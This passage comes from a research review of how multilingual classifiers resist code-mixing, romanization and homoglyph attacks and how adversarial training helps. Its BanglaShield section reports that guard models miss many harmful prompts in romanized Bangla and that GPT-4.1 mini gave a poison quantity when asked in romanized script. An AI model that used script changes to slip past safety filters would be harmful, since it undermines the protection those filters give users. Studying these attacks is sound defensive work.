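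### Whether the model becomes less tied to particular languages

Tan and Joty argue that CAT makes the model's internal representations more language-invariant, so that a sentence has much the same representation at the final layer whatever language it is in. Their best evidence is the test with premise and hypothesis in different languages. Accuracy on this test falls below clean accuracy by 8.0 points for the English-only model, 5.2 for the translate-train model and only 1.6 for the CAT model. The two sentences in each pair share few words, so the CAT model evidently relies less on shared words than the others do. The test involves no attack, and every sentence in it is a human translation, but each sentence is in a single language. Tan and Joty did not test CAT on code-mixed text written by people.

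CAT also trains the model on comparisons like those in this test. It chooses languages for the premise and hypothesis separately, so the model often has to compare Spanish words with German ones, while the translate-train model saw no comparable examples. The small loss may show that the model has learned to match words across the training languages, which is useful but falls short of language-invariance. Checking whether the protection extends to languages that CAT never used would be a better test of language-invariance.

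Another part of CAT's gain may have little to do with foreign words. In *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training*, Huang, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned mBERT on English examples, either replacing some words with English synonyms or adding random noise to the numbers that represent each word. Both methods improved accuracy more on pairs in two different languages than on pairs in one language. These models saw no foreign words in fine-tuning and learned only to tolerate small changes to the input. CAT could teach the same tolerance, because it uses ten versions of each example. Giving a model nine English paraphrases of each example would show how much of CAT's gain depends on other languages.

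As further evidence, Tan and Joty plotted the models' representations of the XNLI sentences. They passed every sentence through each model, took the vector from which the final layer computes its answer, and plotted it as a point on a plane using t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. The Chinese, Hindi, Thai and Urdu sentences formed distinct clusters for the English-only model, while the languages overlapped much more for the CAT model.

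The missing clusters are weak evidence that the language information is gone. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) gives real examples in which t-SNE hid clusters that were strongly present in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that the strength of the clusters in the data cannot always be inferred from the plot. A simple alternative is to train a small classifier on the lists of numbers, which *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes* (2022) recommends doing before making any such plot. Here the classifier would be trained to predict the language of each sentence. If it succeeded on the CAT model, the language information would still be there.

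Removing language information also does not guarantee a better model. DANN trains the encoder to remove it, yet has the lowest score in the table on both unaltered text and pairs in different languages.

*Neither Here Nor There* (2026) suggests that training on mixed text can even make an encoder's representations of two languages less similar. Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues collected 21,139 sentences in three versions: English, Hindi in Devanagari, and mixed Hindi–English in Latin letters. They gave an encoder a sentence in one version and checked whether, among eleven candidates in another version, the same sentence had the closest representation. Guessing would succeed 9% of the time. The table shows the success rate, averaged over both directions, for XLM-R base and two versions of it that other researchers had pretrained further on mixed text.

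| Model | English and mixed | English and Hindi | Hindi and mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R base | 50.6 | 56.6 | 39.4 |
| Further pretrained, Hindi in Latin letters | 68.5 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Further pretrained, Devanagari included | 89.7 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

With Latin letters only, English and mixed sentences moved closer together, but English and Hindi moved apart. Including Devanagari prevented this separation. CAT keeps each language in its own script and takes its phrases from translations, so it may be closer to the third row than to the second. But these models were trained only to predict hidden words, not to perform a task, so only a similar measurement on a CAT model could confirm this. Accuracy on mixed sentences alone would not show whether the languages were moving apart.

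Mixing may also need to include the text whose content should carry over between languages. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) randomly swapped English and Arabic words in 1% to 60% of documents during pretraining, but did not mix the documents whose content the model was meant to share across languages. The model failed to share that content at any of these rates. CAT, however, mixes the task examples themselves, so its success gives little reason to expect that mixing other text would help the same task.

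### Learning to predict hidden words in mixed text

Birshert and Artemova tried a method that needs no labels for the mixed sentences. For each of the other six languages, they took the English travel requests from their training set and replaced each word, with a probability of 0.5, by its aligned equivalent in that language. This gave 29,304 mixed requests. They then trained mBERT and XLM-R to predict hidden words in these requests, as in ordinary pretraining, before training both models on the travel task.

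For example, training might hide the word *para* in *find flights disponíveis from kansas city para newark*. The model must then use mostly English words to predict a Portuguese one, which should strengthen the links between the two languages. Like CAT, the method picks replacements without using the model's loss.

The table shows roughly how the reported gains change the share of requests that the models interpret completely correctly. The protected scores are estimates because Birshert and Artemova describe them as relative gains, with scores doubling for models trained on English and rising by about 15% for models trained on all seven languages.

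| Training languages | Attack | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | Phrase-level | 10% | about 20% |
| English only | Word-level | 5% | nearly 10% |
| All seven | Phrase-level | 35% | about 40% |
| All seven | Word-level | 14% | about 16% |

Even after the doubling, the English-only models still fail on at least four requests in five. The models trained on all seven languages, which were right on 83% of requests before the attack, gain little. This fits the CAT results, where ordinary translations provided much of the benefit. A model that has already learned the task in seven languages has less to gain from seeing them mixed.

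The effects on unaltered text were small for the models trained on all languages and uneven for the others. The English-only models became slightly better at recognizing intents in the European languages but worse in Japanese and Chinese. Slot labelling improved for XLM-R and deteriorated for mBERT. Intent accuracy in the Asian languages also fell somewhat under attack. Birshert and Artemova's aligner may be partly responsible, since word alignment is harder when word order differs, but they don't test this.

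The gains are hard to interpret for two reasons. The protected models were also trained on extra travel requests containing words from all seven languages, so some of the benefit could come from the vocabulary rather than the mixing. Training models to predict hidden words in the unmixed translations would have been a useful control. Birshert and Artemova also do not say explicitly whether they reran the attacks against the protected models. If they reused the old adversarial examples, retraining alone could explain some of the improvement.

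### What happens without the original sentences

CAT keeps the English originals in the training data. Adilazuarda and colleagues tested the effect of leaving originals out. Their training method, IndoRobusta-Shot, uses sentences from their attack, which translates the words that most support the right answer. They compared three ways of fine-tuning: on the mixed sentences only, on the originals and then the mixed sentences (two-step tuning), and on both together (joint tuning).

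The table shows accuracy on Indonesian sentiment for two of the five models.

| Tuning | IndoBERT base, original | IndoBERT base, mixed | XLM-R large, original | XLM-R large, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 91.00 | 88.00 | 94.07 | 91.40 |
| Mixed only | 45.10 | 93.51 | 63.06 | 95.07 |
| Two-step | 89.81 | 92.68 | 85.96 | 95.35 |
| Joint | 92.52 | 90.71 | 95.35 | 93.99 |

Mixed-only tuning greatly reduces accuracy on ordinary Indonesian. After it, IndoBERT base classifies 93.51% of the mixed reviews correctly but fewer than half of the original ones. Two-step tuning mostly avoids this drop for IndoBERT base, but it lowers XLM-R base's accuracy on the original reviews from 91.53% to 68.08%. Of the three methods, only joint tuning improved every model on both kinds of text.

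The mixed test must consist of static adversaries, generated by attacking an earlier model. The attack leaves a sentence unaltered if the model already gets it wrong, so a model with 45.10% accuracy on the originals could not score higher than that under a fresh attack, yet this one scored 93.51% on the mixed test. The gains on mixed text may therefore overstate the protection against fresh attacks, as they did for CAT.

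Most words in the mixed reviews are still Indonesian, so the collapse can't mean that IndoBERT lost its knowledge of the language. The way the attack chooses words suggests three better explanations. The simplest is that the training data lack the Indonesian words that decide a review's label. If the attack replaces *enak* ("tasty") with "nice" wherever *enak* decides the label, the model gets little chance to learn from the Indonesian word.

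The foreign words may also reveal the correct label. The attack uses that label to rank the words, so in a positive review that praises the food but complains about slow service, it translates the praise and leaves the complaint in Indonesian. A model trained on such reviews can learn to rely on the foreign words and ignore the rest. This works on the code-mixed test set because the attack used the correct labels there too, but ordinary reviews have no foreign words to rely on.

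*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports a similar effect, called label leaking, in image classifiers. After training on images altered using their correct labels, the classifiers did much better on altered images than on clean ones. The effect disappeared when the researchers altered the images without using the correct labels.

The third explanation is that unaltered reviews are rare and unusual in the mixed training set. They are the ones the earlier model misclassified, and their wording tends to suggest the wrong label. A model could learn from them to discount the obvious reading of any review written entirely in Indonesian.

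A rough calculation shows how strongly the mixed-only model depends on the alterations. If the mixed test came from an attack on the original IndoBERT base, which classified 91% of the reviews correctly, the attack altered those 91% and left the rest unchanged. Even if the mixed-only model got every unaltered review right, it would need about 93% accuracy on the altered ones to reach 93.51% overall. But it can have been right on at most half of those same reviews in plain Indonesian. The foreign words, which should have made the reviews harder to classify, made them far easier for this model.

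The results on emotion fit the first two explanations. In the emotion data, fewer of the translated words are related to the answer, and the five models lost an average of 18 points on the original sentences after mixed-only tuning, compared with 33 on sentiment. XLM-R large lost only seven. However, the experiment cannot distinguish between the three explanations. Translating randomly chosen words would help, because it would remove the clue to the answer while keeping the text mixed.

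Image classifiers can collapse in the same way. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes classifiers trained on altered photographs with their original labels. One of them correctly classified only 6.25% of clean photographs in ten categories, which is worse than guessing. The cause is somewhat different, because the alterations add traces of a wrong category, which the classifier learns to connect with the original label. But in both cases the model learned patterns that an attack had introduced and did badly without them.

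CAT is much less exposed to these problems. It keeps the originals and picks phrases without regard to the answer, so a foreign phrase gives no clue to which words are decisive. Joint tuning also keeps the originals, but its mixed sentences still contain this clue. Joint tuning raised the five models' accuracy on original text by an average of 1.6 points for sentiment and 1.2 for emotion. Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute this to the mixed data, but they also allowed up to fifteen epochs for joint tuning, compared with five or ten for the original models, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

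### Random mixes or searched ones

CAT picks its mixes at random, so its results don't show whether training on the most damaging sentences would work better. Finding those sentences takes much more computation. For a sentence of twenty words and two embedded languages, Bumblebee runs the model about forty times, while a training step takes roughly as much computation as three runs. Searching for one sentence and training on it therefore takes about as much computation as training on fourteen random ones. A fair experiment would give both methods the same computing time and then run new attacks on both models. Nobody seems to have published one, but three studies come close.

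Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, made the mixed sentences gradually harder by first replacing words that hardly affect the prediction and then more important ones. A model that has learned from *All les services were great* that *les* means "the" can use this in the harder *All les services waren great*. They tested mBERT on PAWS-X, where a model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, and averaged its accuracy over six languages other than English.

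| Mixed training sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 84.8 |
| Hard to easy | 85.7 |
| Easy to hard | 86.3 |

Choosing words by importance beat choosing them at random, whether training started with easy or hard sentences, and starting with easy ones worked best. This suggests that a model shouldn't be trained on the most damaging mixes first, as it would be if Bumblebee generated all of its training data. However, the differences are small, and Li, Hu and colleagues measured accuracy only on unaltered sentences in other languages.

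Huang and colleagues compared worst-case and random changes more directly, though they changed the numbers that represent words instead of the words themselves. On PAWS-X, mBERT averaged 83.4 after ordinary training, 84.0 after training on worst-case changes and 85.5 after training on random changes. On XNLI, both kinds of change left the average at 66.0, while random English synonyms raised it to 67.6. They argue that differences between languages are not designed to fool a model, so preparing for the average case is more useful than preparing for the worst.

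Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Adversarial Training in Self-Learning for Cross-Lingual Text Classification*, found the reverse. They also perturbed the word embeddings, but tested mBERT on mixed text. To make this text, they replaced every word they could in English news articles with a dictionary translation, which was 32% to 52% of all words, depending on the language. The model had to name the topic of each article.

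| Training | Unaltered English | Mixed with German | Mixed with Russian | Average of seven mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0 | 83.5 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| Random changes | 92.4 | 86.7 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| Worst-case changes | 94.4 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 90.1 |

Worst-case training gained about four points on mixed text, three times the gain from random changes, without lowering accuracy in English. It used more compute than training with random changes because it needs an extra calculation at every step to find the worst change. That calculation still takes much less compute than forty runs of the model, and the training required no foreign words.

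The conflict with Huang and colleagues' results may come from differences between the tests. Articles with up to half of their words replaced are further from ordinary text than professional translations are, so training on worst-case changes may help more with those articles. But the tasks also differ, and Dong and colleagues found that training on worst-case changes also worked better than training on random ones for unaltered articles in other languages. For German, accuracy was 82.2% with worst-case changes and 79.3% with random ones.

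The method of random mixing can matter as much as whether a search is used. *Incorporating Lexical and Syntactic Knowledge for Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2024) reports the best transfer when 40% to 50% of the words are replaced, which supports CAT's choice of $\rho=0.5$. In the same experiments, inserting words only from the test language worked best, and choosing languages at random worked worst. Li, Hu and colleagues found the opposite on PAWS-X, where mixing in one language at a time lowered accuracy from 86.3 to 85.2. Tan and Joty report results for CAT with only one combination of settings, so we don't know how much more protection a different number of languages or copies would give.

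## Whether the protection extends to other languages, scripts and kinds of change

CAT takes its foreign phrases from the languages of XNLI, so a test in those languages can't show whether the model has become better at reading mixed sentences in general or has only learned which Swahili and Hindi words correspond to which English ones. To find out, researchers have to change something that training kept fixed, such as the embedded language, the script or the kind of alteration.

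### Languages that the training left out

Tan and Joty reran Bumblebee against each model using Filipino, and then using Indonesian and Filipino together. None of the models had seen either language during fine-tuning. Both languages are Austronesian, and none of XNLI's fifteen languages belongs to that family.

| Embedded languages | English only | Translate-train | CAT | Gain from translations | Further gain from mixing |
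|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 36.96 | 44.37 | 49.14 | 7.41 | 4.77 |
| Indonesian and Filipino | 24.83 | 33.23 | 38.16 | 8.40 | 4.93 |

The CAT model beat the English-only model by 20 points under attack with Swahili, which CAT had used, and by 12 points with Filipino. When the attacks embedded two languages, the lead was 19 points for Hindi and Urdu and 13 for Indonesian and Filipino. So between 60% and 70% of the protection carried over to languages CAT had not used, as far as attacks with different languages can be compared.

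Memorized word pairs can't explain the gain on Filipino. Learning that Swahili *watu* means "people" doesn't help a model with Filipino *tao*. Loanwords may help a little, since Filipino took *mesa* ("table") from Spanish, one of the XNLI languages, but most Filipino words have no related word in those languages. Over 60% of the gain comes from training on whole-sentence translations, and code-mixing adds just under five points.

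Tan and Joty take the result as evidence that CAT makes the model's representations more language-invariant, but the result fits another explanation equally well. CAT replaces about half of the phrases in its training sentences, often with words that the model handles poorly, which trains the model to answer from the words it handles well. That skill would help against attacks that use Filipino even if the model were no better at Filipino than before. An attack with made-up words would distinguish the two explanations. If the CAT model kept its lead under that attack, its tolerance of unknown words would be enough to explain the Filipino result.

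The test also keeps the same attack (Bumblebee), the same task (inference) and English as the source of the grammar. Both languages were new to the fine-tuning but not to XLM-R, whose pretraining text included some Filipino and, as Adilazuarda and colleagues note, Indonesian. Adilazuarda and colleagues trained on mixes with four embedded languages and could have held one out, but they tested only on mixes made by the same method. A language absent from pretraining would be a harder test, and so would one in an unfamiliar script, since Filipino and Indonesian both use Latin letters.

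### The same language in another script

Bangla allows a cleaner test of script, because people write it both in its own script and in Latin letters. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, collected 10,245 Bangla prompts of the kind that people send to chatbots. They took them from six existing datasets and used the datasets' own categories to label each prompt as safe, offensive, harmful or severe. They then prepared three forms of every prompt. In one of them, a customer unhappy with a product's durability asks how to get help from the seller. Four of its words show how the forms differ:

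| Meaning | Native script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| dissatisfied | অসন্তুষ্ট | Unsatisfied | osontushto |
| seller's | বিক্রেতার | seller | bikretar |
| how | কীভাবে | কীভাবে | kibhabe |
| help | সহায়তা | for | sohayota |

For the romanized form, a transliteration model rewrote the prompt in Latin letters and kept the words and their order. For the code-mixed form, Kabir and colleagues assigned English to 60% of the prompts, Hindi to 25% and Urdu to 15%. They machine-translated each prompt into its assigned language, aligned the translation with the original, and replaced a random 35% to 50% of the aligned words with their translations. In the test set, this changed about 40% of all words. The remaining Bangla words stayed in Bangla script.

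The method resembles CAT's, except that Bangla supplies the grammar and the replacements are single words. It also makes similar mistakes. In the example, the aligner matched সহায়তা ("help") with "for". As in CAT, the procedure doesn't depend on how a classifier handles the sentence, so these prompts are random mixes, not adversarial examples.

Kabir and colleagues fine-tuned MuRIL, a 237-million-parameter encoder for Indian languages, on 7,172 of the prompts and tested it on 2,049 others. They kept all three forms of a prompt on the same side of this split, so no test prompt appeared in training in another form. They trained one model on each form and one on all three. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four labels. A label's F1 score combines the share of its prompts that the model finds with how often the model is correct when it uses that label.

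| Tested on | Trained on native script | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

Mixing lowers the accuracy of the model trained on native script by 11 points, and romanization lowers it by 48. Training on mixed prompts instead recovers nearly ten of the 11 points lost to mixing, but only 3.5 of the 48 lost to romanization. The resulting model labels 44.0% of romanized prompts correctly, whereas labeling every prompt safe would get 34.1% right. Most of its training prompts contained English words, but this exposure to Latin letters evidently did little to help it with Bangla words written in them.

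Transfer fails just as badly in the other direction. The model trained on romanized prompts labels 35.3% of the code-mixed ones correctly, barely more than it would by always answering "safe".

These results give a reason to doubt that CAT would protect a model against romanized Hindi. Tan and Joty's attack did more damage in romanized Hindi than in Devanagari, but they tested this on models without CAT, and they kept Hindi and Urdu in their own scripts when comparing training methods. Pretraining cannot be relied on to provide this protection either. MuRIL's pretraining included pairs of the same text in native script and transliteration, but its fine-tuned versions still failed when the script changed.

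The model trained on all three forms does well on each, and it labels 81.7% of the test prompts correctly in every form. Some of its lead over the single-form models may come from having three times as many training examples. Kabir and colleagues conclude that stable performance requires training on romanized prompts and at least one of the other forms. That is plausible, but they didn't train a model on just two forms, so they haven't shown that two are enough.

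The score of 84.4 on romanized prompts also applies only to spellings from one program, which romanized both the training and the test prompts. People who type Bangla in Latin letters improvise their spelling. Nobody checked the generated forms by hand, and each result comes from a single training run. These limits matter less for the large gaps in the table, since a lucky run is unlikely to produce a 40-point difference.

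Kabir and colleagues also tested three existing guard models, which screen prompts before a chatbot answers them, and six general language models used as classifiers. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that each system labelled safe.

| System | Native script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
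| Six language models, average | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| BanglaShield, trained on all three forms | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Code-mixing barely affects these systems, while romanization roughly doubles the share of harmful prompts that PolyGuard and IndicGuard miss. For severe prompts alone, PolyGuard's miss rate rises from 16% in native script to 45% in romanized text, and IndicGuard's from 16% to 52%. Llama Guard 3 appears to improve on romanized text because it flags such text more often in general, including 19.8% of safe prompts, compared with 1.0% of safe prompts in native script.

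The language models' own answers follow the same pattern. They responded appropriately to 78.3% of the unsafe prompts in native script, 77.0% in mixed text and 68.0% in romanized text. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, refused to say how much poison would kill a fox when asked in native script or mixed text, but gave a quantity when asked in romanized Bangla.

BanglaShield's very low miss rates call for more caution than its train-and-test comparison. Unlike the other systems, it was trained on the same six sources that supplied the test set. Most of the safe prompts are also easy to recognize. Of the 698 in the test set, 576 are product complaints that a program inserted into fixed customer-support templates, and BanglaShield labels all of them correctly in all three forms. A model can separate these from requests for weapons or forged documents without judging danger very well. BanglaShield's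 severity errors are more informative. It labels 8.9% of the unsafe prompts too mildly in native script and 12.1% in romanized text.

### Misspellings, lookalike letters and added text

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) had already tested whether protecting an image classifier against one kind of change also protects it against others. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, they trained classifiers against one of five kinds of change at a time and tested them with 32 attacks covering all five. Training against strong elastic distortions, which bend the picture, generally improved accuracy on strongly bent pictures but lowered it under every other type of attack.

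In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) compared adversarial changes to images with six natural ones, such as blur or a dot covering part of the picture. They adjusted each change until it lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy by ten points. Adversarial training increased the accuracy lost to natural changes, in some cases doubling it, while training on natural changes reduced the accuracy lost to adversarial ones. If the same held for text, training on code-mixed sentences written by people would be the safer choice, but blurring a photograph is only distantly similar to mixing languages.

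In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on text. They altered spam messages in nine ways and measured how many a fine-tuned BERT still caught. Six of the alterations are visible, such as an extra letter in a word common in spam. The other three change the character codes behind the text and are hard or impossible to see. A homoglyph attack, for instance, replaces a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks identical.

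They then retrained BERT on only two of the nine alterations, inserted letters and invisible characters, and kept the other seven for testing. For comparison, they trained another copy on all nine. The table shows the percentage of altered spam that each version caught. The scores for the version trained on two alterations are calculated from the published gaps between it and the version trained on all nine.

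| Alteration | Ordinary BERT | Trained on two | Trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter (used in both trainings) | 96.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Invisible characters (used in both trainings) | 94.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| Inserted space | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Deleted letter | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Similar-looking characters, as in *o* → *0* | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
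| Word replaced by a similar one | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 |
| Reversed display order | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 |

Salman and colleagues conclude that protection carries over almost completely within a class of alterations but not to changes of encoding. The model trained on two attacks is at most 2.3 points behind the fully trained model on the five visible alterations it had not trained on, but 19.8 points behind on homoglyphs. Reversed display order matters less in practice, because the reversal was lost when they sent such messages between real phones.

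The first half of this conclusion has little evidence behind it, because ordinary BERT already caught 94% to 97% of the spam with visible alterations, which left little room for improvement. With inserted spaces, the two-attack training achieved half of the gain from full training (2.3 points out of 4.6). With homoglyphs it achieved two thirds (38.4 out of 58.2), although it included no homoglyphs. Homoglyphs remain the largest weakness, but the experiment doesn't show that protection stops at the boundary between classes. That boundary is also debatable, since the training included invisible characters, which change the encoding too.

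Part of the gain on homoglyphs may also come from the model learning to flag any message with odd characters, much as a model trained on Adilazuarda and colleagues' mixed reviews could learn to rely on the foreign words. Salman and colleagues altered only spam, so the characters they introduced were a sign of spam in the training data. Flagging odd characters would raise test scores because the tests contain no altered legitimate messages. But it could also lead the model to flag legitimate messages that mix Russian and English, since these put Cyrillic letters next to Latin ones too.

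Two other details make the figures less certain. The fully trained model was tested on adversarial messages generated before its training, and reused messages of this kind also inflated CAT's scores. The paper also says in one place that the messages for the full training came from the test set, and in another that they came from the training set. If they came from the test set, the fully trained model's scores are too high and the 19.8-point gap is too large.

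An attacker can also add text instead of altering it, as Berezin and colleagues did when they put friendly foreign words after an insult. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that training against word swaps does not reliably help against inserted content. Reward models, which score the answers of other language models, were a partial exception, since training them against inserted content also protected them against swaps. CAT trains only on replaced phrases, so there is little reason to expect it to help a toxicity detector against added text.

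### Why protection reaches new words but not new spellings

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, worked out a condition under which protection carries over. Suppose a model trains against the perturbation family $S(x)$ and then faces a larger family $T(x)$ that contains it. Let $h(x)$ be the list of numbers that the encoder produces for a sentence, and let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be the average worst-case losses over the two families. Then

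$$L_T - L_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert\right]$$

The constants $\rho$ and $\sigma$ limit how sharply the loss and the final layer can change with their inputs. The expectation is the variation, which is the distance between the two permitted versions of a sentence that the encoder places furthest apart, averaged over all sentences. If the encoder represents every version in $T(x)$ almost identically, the model's loss can rise only slightly under the larger family.

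Training on $S(x)$ can pull the versions in $S(x)$ together, but it has no direct effect on other versions. Whether those move too depends on how the encoder already relates them to the versions in training. This fits both the Filipino and Bangla results. XLM-R's pretraining had already brought languages close enough for cross-lingual transfer, so training that pulls Swahili and Hindi towards English may pull Filipino closer too. The encoder behind BanglaShield apparently had no comparably strong link between a Bangla word and its romanized spelling. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a large variation allows protection to fail but doesn't prove that it will.

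The link is weak partly because a tokenizer cuts text into pieces, or tokens, before it enters the model. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, and each has its own list of numbers. The Bangla word for "dissatisfied" in the customer's question combines a prefix meaning "not" with the word for "satisfied". The table shows how a tokenizer might cut it. The cuts and the last two spellings are invented, though a Bangla speaker could well type either spelling.

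| Spelling | Tokens |
|---|---|
| অসন্তুষ্ট | অ + সন্তুষ্ট |
| osontushto | os + ont + ush + to |
| oshontushto | osh + ont + ush + to |
| asantushta | asant + ush + ta |

The native spelling shares no token with the other spellings, so what a classifier has learned about সন্তুষ্ট does not apply to "ont" or "ush", which also occur in many unrelated words. A translation is easier to handle. An attack that replaces the word with "dissatisfied" also changes the tokens, but that English word appears in many sentences the model was trained on, so the model has learned roughly what it means. Romanization also removes information. Kabir and colleagues point out that it merges short and long vowels and writes several Bangla consonants as "s".

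Splitting words into more tokens may make romanized text harder for some models to process, but it does not appear to explain PolyGuard's misses. In the tokenizer described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a Bengali word averages 2.1 tokens in its own script and 3.4 in Latin letters. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) found that romanized text usually takes more tokens than native script with tokenizers designed for Indian languages, but only 28% to 75% as many with the tokenizer of Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model. The version of PolyGuard that Kabir and colleagues tested starts from a Qwen2.5 model, so romanized Bangla should take fewer tokens than Bangla script. Its misses still nearly doubled when the text was romanized.

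Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, tested this theory more directly. They asked Qwen2.5-7B whether two names belonged to the same person. With Marathi instructions, it recognized 35.1% of the matching pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari, where a name takes about three times as many tokens. They then romanized the Devanagari names with five automatic schemes. This cut the average name from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4, but it did not reliably improve the answers. Using each name's established Latin spelling restored performance, but the automatic schemes had reproduced that spelling exactly for fewer than 5% of the names.

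So a familiar spelling seems to matter more than a short one. Familiarity can explain why Latin letters helped here but hurt in Bangla. The Latin forms of these names were conventional spellings that were probably in the model's training data, while romanized Bangla has no standard spelling. Names are a special case, though, and part of the model's failure was that it answered "yes" too rarely in general. Adding a single constant to its scores removed most of the errors.

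Other scripts show similar losses. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokenizer affects language models, reports an average relative drop in accuracy of 0.60 when models read Chinese in Latin letters instead of characters. It also tests homoglyphs, which are different characters that look alike. For example, replacing a letter in "free" with a Cyrillic one leaves the word looking the same to a reader, but the tokenizer can no longer match it to the usual token.

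If tokenization is the main cause, combining models that split text differently should help, because an alteration that breaks up a word for one model may leave it recognizable to another. Salman and colleagues combined their two-attack BERT with two other kinds of classifier and flagged a message if any of the three did. Detection of homoglyph spam rose from 79.7% to 88.6%. This gain may not come from how the models split text, because they also differ in design, and flagging a message on a single vote flags more messages of every kind. The combination wrongly flagged 2.9% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.3% for ordinary BERT.

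## Accuracy on code-mixed text written by people

Tan and Joty, Birshert and Artemova, and Adilazuarda and colleagues all tested their trained models only on sentences that a program had mixed. Einolghozati, Arora and colleagues (2021) had already released about 5,800 real requests to digital assistants in mixed Spanish and English, in *El Volumen Louder Por Favor*, although Birshert and Artemova say that no real mixed requests existed. These requests concern the weather and device settings instead of flights, so Birshert and Artemova would have had to train new models to use them.

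It is unclear whether anyone has since trained a model on code-mixed adversarial examples and tested it on code-mixed text written by people. Several similar experiments either use another kind of adversarial training or train on code-mixed examples without using an adversarial search to select them.

### Adversarial training on Hindi–English tweets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *kk2018 at SemEval-2020 Task 9*, tested adversarial training on natural code-mixed text, but their adversarial examples contained no substituted words. They fine-tuned XLM-R to classify the sentiment of Hindi–English tweets, using 14,000 for training, 3,000 for development and 3,000 for the final test.

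As in Dong and colleagues' experiment, the attack slightly changes the numbers that represent each word. If $x$ stands for the numbers of a whole tweet, the change $r$ is

$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_d\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\,p(\cdot\,|\,x)\;\Vert\;p(\cdot\,|\,x+d)\,\right]$$

Here $d$ is a small random change, KL measures how far the model's output probabilities move, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of $r$. The vector $g$ points in the direction that changes the output fastest. Training adds a penalty to the ordinary loss whenever $r$ changes the output. Choosing $r$ doesn't involve the correct label, so $r$ can't reveal it, unlike the foreign words in Adilazuarda and colleagues' training data, which could.

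The table shows F1 scores as percentages.

| Size of change, $\epsilon$ | Development tweets | Test tweets |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 66.60 | 71.77 |
| 1 | 66.53 | 73.05 |
| 2 | 67.23 | 73.20 |
| 3 | 66.89 | 73.32 |
| 5 | 66.74 | 73.49 |

Adversarial training raised the test score by 1.3 to 1.7 points but the development score by at most 0.6. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of less overfitting, but it could also be chance. A score near 73% on 3,000 tweets has a standard error of about 0.8 points. All four gains are also measured from the same baseline run, so they are all too large if that run scored low by chance.

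Even if the gain is real, it is little evidence about CAT, because these models were trained on 14,000 natural mixed tweets and CAT is meant for languages that have no such data. Liu and colleagues also tried adding Spanish–English tweets to the training set, which made the results worse. Evidently, training on one language pair doesn't necessarily help with another, even when the text is natural.

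### Large gains under attack, small gains on natural text

In *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words*, Mamta, Ahmad and Ekbal measured both resistance to an attack and accuracy on natural text. They wanted models to handle the irregular spelling of romanized Hindi, in which *acha* ("okay") may also be spelled *achha* or *acchha*.

Their method uses Soundex, an old algorithm for indexing words by sound. It keeps the first letter of a word, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits. All three spellings of *acha* become A200, and both "movie" and "moovee" become M100. The model reads each word with its code, as in *movie M100 flop F410*. Before fine-tuning, it learns to predict hidden words and codes in 33,014 Hindi–English sentences. The words are still necessary because Hindi *yar* ("friend") and English "year" share the code Y600.

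Mamta and colleagues also trained a control model on the same sentences without the codes. They then ran a new attack on each model using the sound-based respellings of Das and colleagues. The table compares accuracy with and without the codes.

| Model and task | Natural text, no codes | Natural text, codes | Under attack, no codes | Under attack, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 68.64 | 70.36 | 41.16 | 62.50 |
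| BERT, offensive posts | 88.30 | 88.93 | 53.45 | 66.32 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 66.97 | 66.01 | 40.25 | 51.35 |
| RoBERTa, offensive posts | 84.15 | 84.75 | 57.42 | 60.04 |
| mBERT, sentiment | 66.23 | 67.91 | 44.20 | 58.89 |

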